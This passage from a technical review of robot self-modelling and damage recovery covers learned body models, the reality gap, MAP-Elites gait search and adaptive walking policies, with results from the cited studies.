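They also doubt that 16 movements would be enough for reliable identification. In an earlier simulated experiment by Bongard and Lipson, consistent success took 600 to 1,500 tests. Another group's preliminary work on a humanoid suggested that identifying just eight properties of its body would take thousands of trials.

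Bongard's 2009 paper explores spreading this burden among robots with the same body plan by having them share what they learn. Robots that ran separate searches and exchanged their best self-models did better than robots that fed all their results into a single search. In these experiments, one physical robot stood in for two or three.

### Earlier robots and the claim to be first

The *Science* paper claimed the first demonstration of a physical system that could infer its own topology (the arrangement of its parts) with little prior knowledge and then adjust the resulting model after unexpected damage. Several earlier robots had done part of this.

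The closest precursor Bongard and colleagues cite in their earlier 2006 paper is a wheeled robot built by Keymeulen and colleagues in 1998. It stored examples of how its sensor readings changed after motor commands and used these examples to predict the results of later commands. It had no description of its body, so it could not have distinguished its left wheel from its right.

*Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change* (Bongard and Lipson, 2004) had already combined diagnosing damage with searching for a new behaviour, but its "physical" robot was itself a simulation. In the earlier of the two 2006 papers, the team used the real four-legged robot, but locked its knees and moved it at random. Only one of ten runs found the correct arrangement. The team also claimed in that paper to be the first to infer explicit, predictive robot models from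 physical interaction.

The strongest rival claim comes from robot soccer. The FU-Fighters, a team from Berlin, had small wheeled robots that drove at up to 2 metres per second while a camera and a central computer tracked them. The camera's information was always slightly out of date, so at full speed a robot could be 20 cm from where the computer placed it. Behnke, Egorova and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each robot's actual position from its positions, orientations and commands over the previous six camera frames.

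Alexander Gloye and colleagues then used the same kind of prediction to deal with damage. They disconnected one of a robot's four motors and had the software relearn how the robot responded to commands from observations of its driving. With corrected commands, the robot drove accurately again, though somewhat more slowly. They published this in 2005, a year before the *Science* paper. A web page from the Swiss research institute IDSIA, reposted as *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Selfmodeling Pdf*, quotes their account and calls these robots the first resilient machines to use continuous self-modelling. Schmidhuber (2007) argued for the Berlin work in a letter to *Science*, *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots*.

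The objection is right about the broad claim. The Berlin software predicted how a robot's own body would respond to commands, and it revised those predictions from new data after damage. It therefore meets the three conditions for a self-model, if the camera and central computer that controlled the robot count as part of it. But the software learned only how the robot drove, not how many wheels it had or where they were, so the narrower claim about recovering a body's topology still holds. Bongard's wording in 2009 was similarly narrow. He described the 2006 method as the only one so far that let a robot *explicitly* model its own body.

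## Self-models learned by neural networks

The 2006 robot's software chose among possible arrangements of known parts and tried each one in a physics simulator that people had written. Later projects replace most of this process with a neural network fitted to recordings of the robot's movements. The network needs no list of parts, and it can represent the whole surface of an arm or a soft hand without joints. Several of these projects are described as using no prior knowledge of the body, which is only partly true.

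### From the gripper to the whole arm

Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson of Columbia University published an early example in January 2019, using an arm with four joints. According to the university's announcement, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the arm made about 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training on this data, the network's predictions matched the physical arm to within about 4 cm.

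That is a large error for picking things up. The two-joint arm with a forearm 10% too short missed its cup by only 3 cm. The Columbia arm picked up an object and dropped it into a container in 44% of attempts when it carried out the whole plan without feedback (open loop), and in every attempt when it recalibrated its position between steps (closed loop). A rough self-model can be good enough if the robot corrects its position often.

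To imitate damage, the researchers replaced one part of the arm with a 3D-printed one that moved the gripper further out and changed its angle. The robot detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

This self-model predicted only where the gripper would be. Chen and colleagues, a group that included Kwiatkowski and Lipson, modelled the arm's whole surface in work that appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2022. With X for the point in space and A for the list of joint angles, the function outlined earlier has the form

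distance = F(C(X), K(A))

C, K and F are small neural networks. C converts the point into a list of numbers, K does the same for the joint angles, and F combines the two lists into a single number, the signed distance from the point to the robot's surface. The signed distance is zero on the surface and has opposite signs outside and inside. For a ball with a radius of 5 cm, it is the distance from the centre minus 5 cm, so a point 8 cm from the centre has a signed distance of 3 cm. An arm has no such simple formula, and its surface moves when the joints turn, so the networks have to approximate the function from data.

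The data came from five depth cameras, four around the arm and one above it. A depth camera measures how far away each visible point is, and software merged the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface. The physical arm moved to 7,888 random postures at about 8 seconds each, which took roughly 17 and a half hours. The team also trained a model on 10,000 simulated postures.

The cameras recorded where the surface was, but not how far every other point in the room was from it. The team therefore trained the network without the correct distances, using a penalty with three parts:

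- Everywhere in space, the output should change by 1 cm for every centimetre moved directly towards or away from the body.
- At the measured surface points, the output should be zero and should increase fastest in the direction that points straight out of the body.
- At all other points, an output near zero adds to the penalty, which discourages the network from inventing surfaces where there are none.

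Gradient descent trains the model by changing its weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the penalty. Training took about a day on one graphics processor. The finished model's error was about 1% of the workspace, which would be 1 cm in a workspace a metre across.

### Planning and diagnosis with the learned surface

Gradient descent can also plan movements. The software keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the joint angles. To make the arm touch a small ball, it picks points on the ball's surface, adds up their predicted distances from the arm, and adjusts the angles in the direction that reduces the total. It starts from thousands of postures at once, since a search from a single posture might get stuck before the arm reaches the ball. Five hundred rounds of adjustment took about three seconds. For the two-joint arm, this method would replace the triangle calculation,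 and it would waste fewer attempts than the evolution-like search.

The surface model does not distinguish the gripper from the rest of the arm, so Chen and colleagues attached two extra layers to K and trained them to predict the gripper's position. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained from scratch on the gripper alone. This suggests that learning the whole shape also taught the network how the joints move the gripper.

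To check for collisions, the software adds up the predicted distances from points on an obstacle to the arm and counts a total below a small threshold as a collision. As described, this test could miss a light touch, because the untouched parts of the obstacle would keep the total high. Using the smallest distance instead of the sum would avoid this. In 100 simulated tasks with a 20 cm block in the way, the planner produced 95 paths with no predicted collision, but the arm hit the block on three of them, which would be too many for an arm working near people.

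The same model can help diagnose damage. A sharp rise in its prediction error shows that the body has changed. The software then searches for the joint angles at which the old model best matches the arm's new appearance, and compares them with the commanded angles.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the physical arm in two ways. First they unplugged the data cable of one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°. The best-matching angles had that joint at about 90° whatever the command, so the software reported a broken motor. Then they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The best-matching angles now agreed with the commands, so the software ruled out a motor fault and identified a change in shape. The model adapted to the new body with 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training.

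The diagnosis works by ruling out one of two possibilities that the researchers listed in advance. They left more complex damage, such as a stuck motor combined with a changed shape, to future work.

### Learning from ordinary images

A robot damaged far from a laboratory is unlikely to have five calibrated depth cameras around it. Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera, placed a metre from a four-joint arm. They collected 12,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels and kept 2,000 for testing. Software converted each image into a silhouette of the arm.

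A silhouette contains no depth, so the team trained the network by having it draw silhouettes of its own. For any point in space and any set of joint angles, the network outputs a density σ, which is high where the robot's body fills the point, and a visibility α, which is high where the camera has a clear view. To draw one pixel, the software follows the line of sight from the camera and queries 64 points along it:

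pixel = σ₁α₁ + σ₂α₂ + … + σ₆₄α₆₄

The result should be close to 1 if the line meets the arm and close to 0 if it doesn't. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's image and the real silhouette. At first the network tended to produce empty images, which are mostly correct because most pixels are background. The team restarted the runs where this happened and trained only on the middle of the image for the first 200 rounds.

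One fixed view would still leave the shape ambiguous, since a rod pointing straight at the camera has the same silhouette as a disc. The arm's first two joints solve this problem. One swivels the arm and the other tilts it, so the camera records the rest of the arm from many sides, as if it were moving around a stationary robot. The software builds this in by undoing the two rotations before it passes a point to the network:

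X′ = (R_pitch(A₁) · R_yaw(A₀))⁻¹ X

Here A₀ and A₁ are the angles of the first two joints, and the two R terms are the rotations they produce. The network receives only the converted point X′ and the other two joint angles.

Using this self-model, the physical arm traced a spiral in the air and moved around an obstacle whose position and size the researchers had supplied. They then replaced a link with a bent one. The predicted images no longer matched the camera's, but the mismatch shrank as they retrained the model on sets of 10 to 10,000 new images.

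In *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing*, Hu, Yu and Tan (2024) represented a robot's body with 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from tens of thousands of blurred, coloured ellipsoids. Their software sorts the ellipsoids into groups called bones, and a neural network predicts how each bone moves when the joints turn. The model includes the robot's colours and separates its parts, so a planner can aim any part at a target without extra training.

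The model was trained on 10,000 images of a simulated seven-joint arm, and then on about 1,100 images of a physical four-joint arm in different postures, plus photographs of the physical arm at rest. The model of the simulated arm was less accurate when the joints could move through their full range, especially at the gripper.

### Predicting movement instead of shape

These camera methods need joint angles as input. A soft hand that bends along its whole length has no joint angles to measure, and it may have no sensors at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, work later published in *Nature*, avoid this problem by predicting how each point on the robot moves when the motor commands change. The relationship has the form

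Δx ≈ J(x) Δu

where Δu is a small change in the commands, Δx is the resulting movement of a point x, and J(x) is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. The software that could treat a rake as part of the body used the same kind of table, but estimated it for image pixels while the robot moved. Here a neural network learns it in advance for points in three dimensions.

The two-joint arm shows what such a table contains. With the shoulder at 30° and the elbow at 60°, turning either joint by 1° has these effects:

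| Point on the arm | Shoulder turns by 1° | Elbow turns by 1° |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.87 cm back, 0.60 cm up | 0.52 cm back |
| Elbow | 0.35 cm back, 0.60 cm up | No movement |

The last entry reflects the body's structure, because the elbow motor moves only what lies beyond the elbow. A network that learns this table for every point has learned which motor moves which part. To control the robot, a person can start from the desired movement and calculate the command that should produce it.

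According to *Robots that know themselves*, an account from the team's own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, the robot makes random movements while several cameras film it, and the network learns the robot's shape and Jacobian. After training, the system needs only one camera to control the robot, and it makes about 12 corrections a second.

The team tested the method on a soft hand driven by air pressure, a rigid robotic hand, a 3D-printed arm and a rotating platform without sensors. The soft hand could pinch and grasp. Li and colleagues report accurate closed-loop control across these robots. Frequent corrections probably contribute a good deal to this accuracy, as they did for the 2019 arm, because a Jacobian only has to be roughly right for the next small movement. The method uses no force or touch sensing, which limits it in tasks that depend on contact, and it must be retrained from scratch for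 each new robot.

A walking robot needs to predict how its whole body will move. The 12-motor walker of Hu, Chen and Lipson, described earlier, does this using its own camera and a proposed motor command, without joint or balance sensors. About five times a second, it compares the predicted results of 100 candidate commands and performs the best one.

In simulation, the average prediction error for walking forward with a camera was between 0.0014 and 0.0019, depending on the floor pattern. The error was 0.0024 with an electronic motion sensor instead of the camera, and 0.0031 with neither. The motion sensor alone therefore gave roughly half the improvement that the camera did.

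The researchers then fitted the physical robot with a leg whose lower part they had cut in half, and the robot veered to the right. A second network, which estimates the robot's actual movement from the images, showed that this movement did not match the prediction. The robot moved at random for about 30 minutes and collected 7,000 steps of data. After retraining on this data, it could walk forward again.

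### What "no prior knowledge" leaves out

Evarts writes that the 2019 arm learned "with zero prior knowledge of physics, geometry, or motor dynamics". Hu, Chen and Lipson claim that their walker learned "without any prior knowledge of robot morphology, kinematics, or task". Hu, Lin and Lipson make the narrower claim that their method needs no "kinematic priors", meaning advance information about how the joints move the body. People still supplied some information or equipment in each case.

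| Self-model | Measurements | What people supplied or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Four-joint arm, 2019 | Recorded trajectories | That the gripper's position was the thing to predict |
| Whole-arm surface, 2022 | Joint angles, five calibrated depth cameras | The boundary of the scene, and two possible kinds of damage |
| One-camera arm, 2025 | Joint angles, one camera in a known position | How the first two joints turn, a painted robot, and a plain background |
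| Jacobian method, 2025 | Motor commands, several cameras for training | Nothing about the body's structure, according to MIT CSAIL |
| 12-motor walker | One camera on the robot | A simulator containing a description of the robot, and a program that proposes safe gaits |
| Ellipsoid model, 2024 | Joint angles, images from known camera positions | The number of bones, and a program that cuts the robot out of each image |

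The claim is weakest for the walker. Its network received no body description as input, but the original training data came from a simulated copy of the robot. The researchers built this copy from a URDF file, using the outer shape of the real main body and the measured mass of every component. They also matched the simulator's timing to the physical motors. The relearning after the leg damage is better evidence, because nobody described the broken leg to the software. Even then, the network that measured the robot's actual movement had been trained in the same simulator.

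For the one-camera arm, the researchers programmed in the motion of two of the four joints, so the network had to learn the kinematics of only the other two. The 2024 ellipsoid model needed the number of bones to be set in advance, and a suitable number was not obvious from the joints. Hu, Yu and Tan used eight bones for the seven-joint arm and seven for the four-joint arm because of its large base.

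Most of the claims are reasonable if "no prior knowledge" means that no one entered the link lengths. But damage to the robot can also make the other inputs wrong. If a collision tilted the base of the one-camera arm, the rotations written into the software would no longer be correct, and the network would probably misplace parts of the body to compensate. If the collision moved the camera instead, an undamaged arm would look damaged.

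The plain background is the easiest of these assumptions to test. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, reproduced the one-camera method with its published code and data, then built their own four-joint arm and placed it in front of more realistic backgrounds. They measured how well the extracted silhouette overlapped the true one.

| Background | Original colour-based method | Trained segmentation network |
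|---|---|---|
| Colourful leaves | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Grey pigeons | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Black pigeons | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The original method selects the robot by colour, so it also picked up dark objects in the laboratory and parts of the roof behind the grey pigeons. An overlap of 0.25 means the two silhouettes shared only a quarter of the area they covered together. A self-model trained on such silhouettes would include much of the room as part of the robot's body.

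Rezvani and colleagues' replacement worked much better, but it is a network trained on examples in which the robot's pixels are already marked, so it fixes the problem by adding prior knowledge of what the robot looks like. An overlap of about 0.7 also leaves noticeable errors in the outline.

Blur, random black and white pixels, and electronic noise in the images also raised the error of the reconstructed body, each to between three and five times its normal level. Filters chosen for each type of noise reduced the error almost to normal. However, the researchers knew which filter to use because they had added the noise themselves, whereas a robot with dust on its lens would first have to identify the problem.

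### Why a matching image is not enough

Hu, Lin and Lipson had no separate measurement of their arm's three-dimensional shape, so they scored the model on how well its images matched the camera's. They acknowledge this as a limitation. A result from Hu, Yu and Tan shows that images can match even when an estimate is wrong. Their software estimated the seven joint angles of a simulated arm from two images. The model's drawing of the arm at those angles matched the original images, yet one angle was wrong by 4.5°.

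In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) tested two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that differed only in the position and direction of the joint axes, the lines around which the joints turn. They estimated the axes from images for one model and from measured positions and orientations of the end of the arm for the other.

| | Axes from images | Axes from measured motion |
|---|---|---|
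| Error in predicting the end of the arm | 34.2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Remaining error in the plan, according to the model | About 0.03 mm | About 0.03 mm |
| Actual error after reaching for a target | 7.6 mm | 2.3 mm |

The first model's position error was almost 14 times the other model's, but its images were nearly as good. They scored 0.55 decibels lower on a standard measure of image quality, which corresponds to roughly 13% more squared error per pixel. When Chen and Tan changed the background from white to black, the first model scored slightly higher than the other.

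The second row of the table shows the problem the two-joint arm had with its wrong forearm length. Inside each model, the planner brought the arm almost exactly to the target.

This is partly because some movements barely change an image. One link of the simulated arm is almost a plain cylinder, which looks the same when it turns about its centre line. Training on images can even favour the wrong joint axes. For three of the 12 joints of a simulated four-legged robot, the axes estimated from images matched the images better than the true axes did. When that robot walked using image-based axes, its feet were typically 79 mm from where they should have been, compared with 8 mm for axes from measured motion. It also covered 152 mm instead of 250 mm.

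These experiments show that a good image score is weak evidence of accurate kinematics. This objection applies less to the 2022 whole-arm model, because its training data included measured depth and the team tested how close the arm came to its targets. Chen and Tan used different software and simulated robots, so their results don't show that the earlier self-models were inaccurate.

Chen and Tan's own self-model explicitly stores an axis for each joint. To find an axis, the robot turns one joint while a camera tracks a marker on the end of the arm. The marker moves along an arc, and the axis passes through the arc's centre, perpendicular to the arc's plane. Once all the axes are known, the software calculates the position of each link by applying the joints' rotations in order from the base outwards.

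This structure greatly reduces the data needed for the kinematics. In a separate simulated test, Chen and Tan estimated all seven axes of an arm at once, together with the placement of the marker and the measuring system, a total of 34 unknown numbers. Each measurement of the marker's position and orientation gives six numbers, so at least six measurements are needed. Eight were enough to bring the error below a millimetre, while four gave unstable results. The whole-arm network used thousands of postures, although it also had to learn the arm's shape.

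The drawback of Chen and Tan's method is that people have to supply more of the answer. They must specify which parts connect to each other, which the 2006 robot had to infer. The method also needs joint readings, calibrated cameras, silhouettes and an external measurement of the marker. The kinematic part is therefore close to ordinary calibration and has the same limits.

Chen and Tan also compared the self-model with a calibrated nominal model on a physical six-joint arm. Over 15 postures, the self-model's predictions of the marker's position were typically off by 6.4 mm (the median), and the nominal model's by 11.7 mm. The nominal model used the manufacturer's joint geometry. Its calibration adjusted only the alignment between the arm and the measuring system and the marker's position on the tool, so a full calibration of the arm might have done better.

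The reaching test was less favourable to the self-model. The self-model found usable joint angles for 14 of the 15 targets and the nominal model for 12. On the 12 targets that both could attempt, the nominal model was more accurate, with a median error of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm for the self-model. The test involved one arm, and every joint stayed within 20° of its zero position, so it doesn't show which model is better for general use. Feedback again helped. When the arm used the marker's measured position to correct itself, the self-model's median error over its 14 targets fell from 6.2 mm to 4.3 mm.

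## Evolution-like search and recovery from damage

The robots described so far recovered from damage by correcting a model of their body and using it to plan a new movement. Other methods search for a movement that still works, without correcting the model. They come from evolutionary robotics, which uses evolution-like search to design robots' controllers and sometimes their bodies.

### Evolved creatures, controllers and bodies

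In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. A computer varied the blocks and the networks that drove the joints, and kept the creatures that did best at tasks such as swimming, walking or following a light. Sims supplied the physics and the scoring rules but designed none of the bodies or movements, and none of the creatures had to work outside the simulator.

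Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's book *Evolutionary Robotics* (2000) covers similar searches on physical machines. Many of the experiments used the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. In an early experiment, Floreano and Francesco Mondada scored neural networks on how fast and straight they drove the robot and how well they kept it away from obstacles. They tested every network on the robot itself, which avoided simulation errors, but the search took days.

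Jordan Pollack and Hod Lipson, who later worked on the 2006 robot, also evolved bodies that a machine could print. In their 2000 *Nature* paper, software assembled simulated crawling robots from bars, motors and artificial neurons. A 3D printer made the best ones, and people only had to fit the motors. The printed robots crawled, but some covered much less ground than their simulated versions because their limbs slipped.

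### The reality gap

The slipping limbs are an example of the reality gap, the difference between simulated and physical performance. Every simulator has errors, and search makes them more harmful because it keeps the highest-scoring behaviours, which include both good ones and ones the simulator overrates.

Suppose 1,000 gaits would each move a robot at 0.20 metres per second, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error of typically 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.36, but the robot will still walk at 0.20 when it uses that gait. With a million gaits, the highest estimate rises to about 0.44. Real simulator errors are less random, since similar gaits share them, but they also make the chosen gait look faster than it is.

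One remedy is to add noise to the simulated sensors and motors, so that behaviours that depend on exact readings score badly. Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested this on a Khepera robot in 1995. Controllers transferred best to the real robot when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. Researchers still use this remedy. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, 2026) trained a walking policy for a 68 kg four-legged robot and added errors of up to 0.05 radians, or about 3°, to its joint readings.

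Another remedy is to randomly vary the simulated body and ground from trial to trial. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* that the aim is for the real world to look like one more sample from the training set. Gravina and colleagues varied the mass of each body part by up to 20% either way, the torso's mass by between −5 and +10 kg, and the friction of the ground. But one policy has to cope with every variant, so it may be more cautious than the real robot requires.

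Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux scored behaviours by how well they transfer from simulation to a physical robot. Their method uses a few physical trials to learn where the simulator is wrong, and predicts the error for behaviours the robot has not tried. It then searches for behaviours that are both fast in simulation and likely to transfer.

The T-Resilience algorithm, mentioned earlier for its test against self-modelling, applies this idea to damage. It keeps the simulator of the intact robot and treats the damage as a very large reality gap. A gait that relies on a broken leg transfers badly, so the search moves away from it. The six-legged robot needed 25 physical trials and about 20 minutes to recover.

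### MAP-Elites: keeping thousands of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues reduced the recovery time to about a minute by doing most of the search before the robot was damaged. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and its task was to walk forward as fast as possible.

Thirty-six numbers define a gait, six for each leg. Each leg's six numbers set the size, timing and shape of the repeating movements of two joints, and the leg's third motor mirrors the second. Each number can take 21 values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits.

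An ordinary search would keep only the fastest of these gaits. But the fastest gait on an intact robot probably uses all six legs, so it may be useless when one is missing. Cully and colleagues wanted a collection of fairly fast gaits that differed from each other. They described each gait by the proportion of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Six legs with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and each combination is a cell in what they call a behaviour-performance map.

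The algorithm that fills the map is MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites":

1. Generate 400 random gaits.
2. Simulate each gait for five seconds, and record how far the robot travels and how long each leg touches the ground.
3. Store the gait in the cell that matches its leg contacts if the cell is empty or holds a slower gait. Otherwise discard it.
4. Pick a stored gait at random and copy it, giving each of its 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing to a random value.
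5. Simulate the copy and store or discard it by the same rule. It may belong in a different cell from the original.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the total reaches 40 million simulations.

A new gait competes only with the gait in its own cell, so a gait that hardly uses the middle left leg stays in the map even if thousands of gaits in other cells are faster.

Building one map took two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced about 13,000 gaits. The other cells stayed empty, some perhaps because no gait fits them. For example, a robot can't walk with all six legs permanently in the air.

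Copying stored gaits works much better than generating new ones at random, because a small change to a good gait of one type often produces a good gait of another type. After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had filled 83% of the cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 metres per second. Random generation had filled 55%, with an average of 0.06.

### Choosing which gait to try

The map predicts how fast each gait would be on an intact robot. After damage, many of these predictions are wrong, and the robot has to find a good gait without testing all 13,000. It starts this search when its performance drops by an amount people set in advance.

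The software corrects the map with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity and the uncertainty of each estimate. Here it estimates the difference between real and simulated speed, and assumes that this difference is similar for similar gaits. The similarity of two gaits depends on the distance *d* between their leg contacts:

similarity = (1 + s + s²/3) · exp(−s), where s = √5 · d / 0.4

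It is 1 for identical leg contacts, 0.75 at a distance of 0.25, and only 0.06 at a distance of 1. The corrected speed μ and uncertainty σ of a gait x are

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀ K⁻¹ (m − p)

σ²(x) = 1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

P(x) is the map's original prediction for gait x. The list m holds the measured speeds of the gaits tested so far, and the list p holds the map's original predictions for them. The list k holds the similarity of x to each tested gait, and the table K holds the similarities of the tested gaits to each other, with a small allowance for measurement noise. After a single test, the first formula changes the prediction for every other gait by the error in the tested gait's prediction, multiplied by the similarity between the two gaits.

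The next gait to try is the one with the highest value of

μ(x) + 0.05 σ(x)

The second term favours gaits that the robot knows little about. Cully and colleagues gave it a low weight because MAP-Elites had already done most of the exploring. The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest μ in the map, or after 20 trials.

Suppose the robot loses its middle left leg. The table follows four invented gaits, using the real formulas and settings. Gaits A and B are 0.25 apart, and all other pairs are 1 apart. Speeds are in metres per second.

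| Gait | Use of the missing leg | Original prediction | After trying A (0.10) | After trying C (0.14) | After trying D (0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heavy | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | Heavy | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | Moderate | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| D | Very little | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The robot tries A first, because A has the highest prediction, and walks at 0.10 instead of the predicted 0.36. This result also lowers the prediction for B by about 0.20, so the robot never tries B. C and D are too different from A for their predictions to change much. The robot tries C next, because it now has the highest prediction, and again walks more slowly than predicted. It then tries D and reaches 0.26. The search stops there because 0.26 is more than 90% of the highest remaining prediction.

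The software finds only that one region of the map performs worse than predicted and another does not, without ever detecting that a leg is missing. In the physical experiment with this damage, good gaits remained mainly in the part of the map that used the missing leg least.

### Results on the walking robot and the arm

The team tested six conditions on the physical robot, with 40 runs each, and compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait that alternates between two sets of three legs. Speeds are medians in metres per second.

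| Condition | Speed after search | Hand-designed gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Ninety per cent of runs took between 24 and 134 seconds. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials.

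With one leg missing, the robot walked at about two-thirds of its undamaged speed, and with two missing, at about half. This comparison is more useful than the one with the hand-designed gait, which nobody adapted to the damage. The reported recovery times may be slightly too short. Each trial took about eight seconds, including five seconds of walking, but Verma and colleagues point out that the method requires the robot to return to its initial state between trials. A later variant, reset-free trial and error, removes this requirement by choosing each action based on the robot's current state.

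The second robot, an arm with eight joints, had to drop a ball into a bin. Its map stored one posture for each of more than 11,000 gripper positions, with preference given to postures in which all the joints bent by similar amounts. The tests covered 14 combinations of damage, including stuck joints and joints with a permanent offset of 45°, with 15 runs for each combination.

In 12 of the 14 conditions, the arm got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run, typically in fewer than 11 trials and under 30 seconds. In the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. Cully and colleagues explain that the map did not contain the postures needed in those two conditions. It kept only one posture for each final gripper position, so it left out most of the alternatives that a damaged arm might need. The method cannot produce a new behaviour when no stored one copes with the damage.

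Simulated tests suggest that the map matters more than the method for searching it. With one leg removed and 17 trials allowed, the robot reached 0.26 metres per second using the full method and 0.21 using gaits picked at random from the map. It reached only 0.04 when a similar statistical search was applied directly to the 36 numbers, without a map.

The choice of leg contacts to describe the gaits mattered less. The team also built maps from six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63 that included energy use and body tilt, and got similar results. Slopes of up to 10° also made little difference, but recovery was slower and less successful on steeper ones.

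### Repairing the self-model or searching stored gaits

A robot that repairs its self-model gains a new gait and can also plan for a task nobody anticipated, such as stepping sideways through an opening. If the model is explicit, people can inspect it to see what broke. But the model may be wrong, as it often was for the 2006 robot, and even a correct one does not close the reality gap.

Searching stored gaits avoids both problems, because the robot measures each gait on its real, damaged body. The method does not require finding out whether a motor has failed, a leg has bent or the floor has become slippery, but it also gives technicians no diagnosis. The walking robot's map covers only walking forward. The arm's map is more flexible, because it can be used for any target within reach.

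Verma and colleagues object that the map takes a lot of computation to create and that the Gaussian process adds more. The first point is fair, although one map can serve every robot of the same design. The second seems minor, because choosing the tenth trial took only about 0.3 seconds. The most demanding calculation was using data from the robot's depth camera to measure how far it had walked.

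One approach is to diagnose the damage first and then adapt to it. A neural network compares the damaged robot's sensor readings with those of a simulated healthy one and assigns the damage to a class, which a single walking policy receives as an extra input. The number of classes grows quickly. With two types of damage and at most two damaged legs, a four-legged robot needs 33 classes and a six-legged one needs 73. The network would have to assign a leg bent in some unlisted way to one of the existing classes. The method was tested only in simulation.

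Cully and colleagues accurately describe their method as recovery without diagnosis, but the robot still needs a model of its body. All the stored gaits came from a simulator of the intact robot, for which the team had weighed the body and each part of the legs. Running the 40 million simulated tests on the physical robot, at eight seconds each, would take about ten years.

The simulator is a factory-supplied description rather than a self-model, because the robot never revises it. The corrected map is closer to a self-model, since it predicts how this body will move with each stored gait and the robot updates it with its own data. But it contains nothing about legs or joints, so it can't predict the results of movements outside the stored set. The method therefore avoids the need to repair a body model, but it still needs one to start with.

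The two approaches can also be combined. Cully and colleagues note that a robot could discover the simulator automatically, and cite the 2006 robot as an example. A robot could then learn a model of its body, use it to build its own map, and search the map after damage. Any mistakes in the model would carry over into the map, and building the map would take either a powerful computer or a lot of time.

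### Policies trained to adapt within seconds

A robot whose knee fails halfway down a ramp needs to adapt in fewer than eight trials. A third approach trains a policy in simulation on many damaged or altered bodies, and gives it a short record of recent commands and sensor readings. If a knee should have bent by 10° but bent by only 2°, the policy can use the mismatch to change its next command. The weights stay fixed after training, so in Nguyen and colleagues' terms this is a temporary change in behaviour rather than a lasting update.

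Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, make the estimate of the damage explicit. They give each joint a health value *h* between 0 and 1, and model damage as

executed command = h × intended command

One network estimates *h* for every joint from the last ten time steps, and the policy receives these estimates with its usual inputs. On flat ground, a simulated Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, scored 12.4 with an ordinary policy and 36.1 with the full method. A policy trained on the same damage but without health estimates scored 18.2. Training on damage therefore helped much less than estimating which joints were weak. These results come from simulation, and real motors can also respond late or intermittently, which a single multiplier does not represent.

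In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a physical Go2. Their software estimates the limits of each joint and the mass of the trunk from 0.4 seconds of movement, and the policy adjusts its gait to the estimates. When one front leg could hardly bend, the robot used it as a crutch. The table compares the policy's results when it used the estimates with its results when it used the standard description of the robot. A trial counted as a failure if the robot fell or a joint moved too fast.

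| Change to the robot | Successes with the standard description | Successes with estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The estimates helped in every condition, but with ten trials each, the differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance. Li and colleagues describe the robot as walking stably with a fully locked leg or a 5 kg load. That description is generous, because the method failed in at least half of the trials with the heavier load and in most trials with the tightest joint limits. They imposed the limits in software, so the leg had no mechanical damage.

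This method comes close to repairing a self-model, because the estimates describe the body in readable form and change with new data. But the software can adjust only the quantities its designers chose, so it could register a stiff knee but not a missing foot.

A policy can also adapt without producing a readable estimate. Gravina and colleagues trained a policy to cope with a sudden loss of power in any one joint of their 68 kg robot. Adding one past set of readings to the current one gave most of the benefit. After a knee failure, the robot often switched to walking on three legs. A heavy robot can't recover with quick extra steps as easily as a light one, so the policy also controls the rhythm of its steps. The team tested the policy on stairs and slopes only in simulation. In the physical demonstration, the robot coped with one failed knee on flat ground.

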